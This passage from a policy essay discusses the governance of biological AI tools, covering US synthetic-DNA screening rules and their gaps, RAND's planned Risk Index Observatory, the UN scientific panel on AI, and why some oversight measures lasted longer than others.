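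*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also warned that NIST had much to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding.

### Does screening make it less necessary to cover the tools?

Screening is attractive because it works on the product, so a supplier can apply the same check whether the customer got the design from a chatbot, a protein model or an old scientific paper. A government that cannot test a thousand tools could concentrate on the companies that make the DNA. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology. Their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both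 orders and customers by 2030.

Experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in 2025 similarly thought the most practical measures available were outside the AI model, and several singled out screening. But they wanted screening used alongside other measures, including safeguards on the models themselves.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders. ChinaTalk notes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, which makes the letter easy for AI companies to sign. But many suppliers also want binding rules. Gammack, an industry executive, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip screening can take business from those that screen.

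Gammack also states the main objection to relying on screening. Most current systems look for sequences that resemble known pathogens and toxins, and AI can help design sequences that keep a dangerous function without the resemblance. If so, better biological tools could weaken the screening that was meant to make them less of a concern. Finding out how much requires studying what the tools can design.

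In 2024, the American institute asked whether chem-bio models would strengthen or weaken screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. These tests would examine biological tools indirectly, through their output, and might be the most realistic way for an American agency to start.

Screening has gaps in coverage too. The 2026 policy applies only to buyers with federal funding. A Senate bill, described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would extend the screening duty to gene-synthesis providers generally. American law can't bind suppliers elsewhere, and ChinaTalk counts about 34% of the world's suppliers in China. Hopkins (2026) is more optimistic in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers that want American customers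 may adopt American standards without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

The view that screening reduces the need to cover the tools is therefore partly right. It is most convincing for tools whose designs someone would have to order as DNA, and for threats that resemble known ones. It does not apply to the chemical half of the institute's request, because toxic chemicals are not ordered from DNA suppliers.

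### RAND's Risk Index Observatory

Researchers outside government have tracked specialised tools more closely than most governments have. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a successor to the Global Risk Index, to assess biological tools as they appear and warn governments early about the worrying ones.

RAND plans to have software search the web for new tools and a specialised language model read their technical descriptions. Experts would then review the tools the software ranked highest. The public would see summaries, while detailed assessments would be restricted to trusted governments. Their officials, at least, could then learn which tools had caused concern, which the published index doesn't show.

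A calculator would also let developers enter a model's characteristics and release plans and receive an estimate of its risk, with suggested safeguards. RAND stresses that this would not be a safety certificate. The calculator could help developers before release, when safeguards are still useful, but only if they chose to use it and answered honestly.

The observatory would still assess tools from documents rather than by running them. It is intended for governments, but RAND's description of the project names no funder and no government that uses it. The more ambitious features are still plans. For now, the observatory is better evidence that researchers think continuous monitoring is feasible than that any government has adopted it.

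### The United Nations and other bodies

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its remit isn't confined to general-purpose models, so it could examine a hazardous protein model without having to decide whether the model was general-purpose.

It is too early to say whether the panel will cover specialised tools. Bengio and colleagues associated it with broad social concerns such as fairness and privacy. If they were right, the panel and the International AI Safety Report could each leave biological tools to the other. But their description is second-hand and was written to distinguish their own subject from the panel's, so it is weak evidence of what the panel's members intend.

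Biosecurity experts have also looked to other international organisations. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative brought about 25 of them together alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes the Biological Weapons Convention as poorly suited to risks from AI, which it long predates. Participants suggested that the World Health Organization and UN institutes could act as focal points, and that willing countries and organisations could start without waiting for everyone else. These were only proposals, and the summit's main statement did not mention biosecurity.

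### Why some measures lasted longer than others

Coverage of the tools depended on a few people and one legal instrument. The White House wrote the reporting rule, which an incoming president could end with a signature, and a small institute ran the request for information. Congress had passed neither. The new administration also halted the screening framework, and providers waited 18 months before it issued a stricter replacement.

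Screening had supporters that the reporting rule lacked. Hopkins attributes its momentum to an unusual combination of national-security concern in both parties and an industry that wants the requirements in law. Suppliers had also been screening voluntarily for years, so officials could build on existing practice. No comparable group lobbied for a duty to report on biological models. Many of the developers are academics, who would have faced extra paperwork with no commercial benefit. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting complained that work on AI and biology lacked champions and that responsibility was scattered across agencies.

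Politics best explains why the American reporting rule ended. The new president opposed the order that contained it, and biological tools were a small part of that large order. There is no sign that anyone set out to protect these tools from scrutiny.

Biden's officials wrote a threshold and the institute wrote a definition even though testing was difficult. The rule also needed little government capacity, because developers do most of the work of reporting. The drafters at Seoul could have asked companies to disclose their large biological models on the same terms, even before a test for them existed.

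A government's capacity and the difficulty of the task matter more once it has to check something. The institute's unanswered questions in 2024 were hard ones about evaluation. NIST's new screening duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and its AI centre was already short of money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also points out that a future administration could revise the 2026 policy, as this one revised the last, which is one reason it wants Congress to put screening into law.
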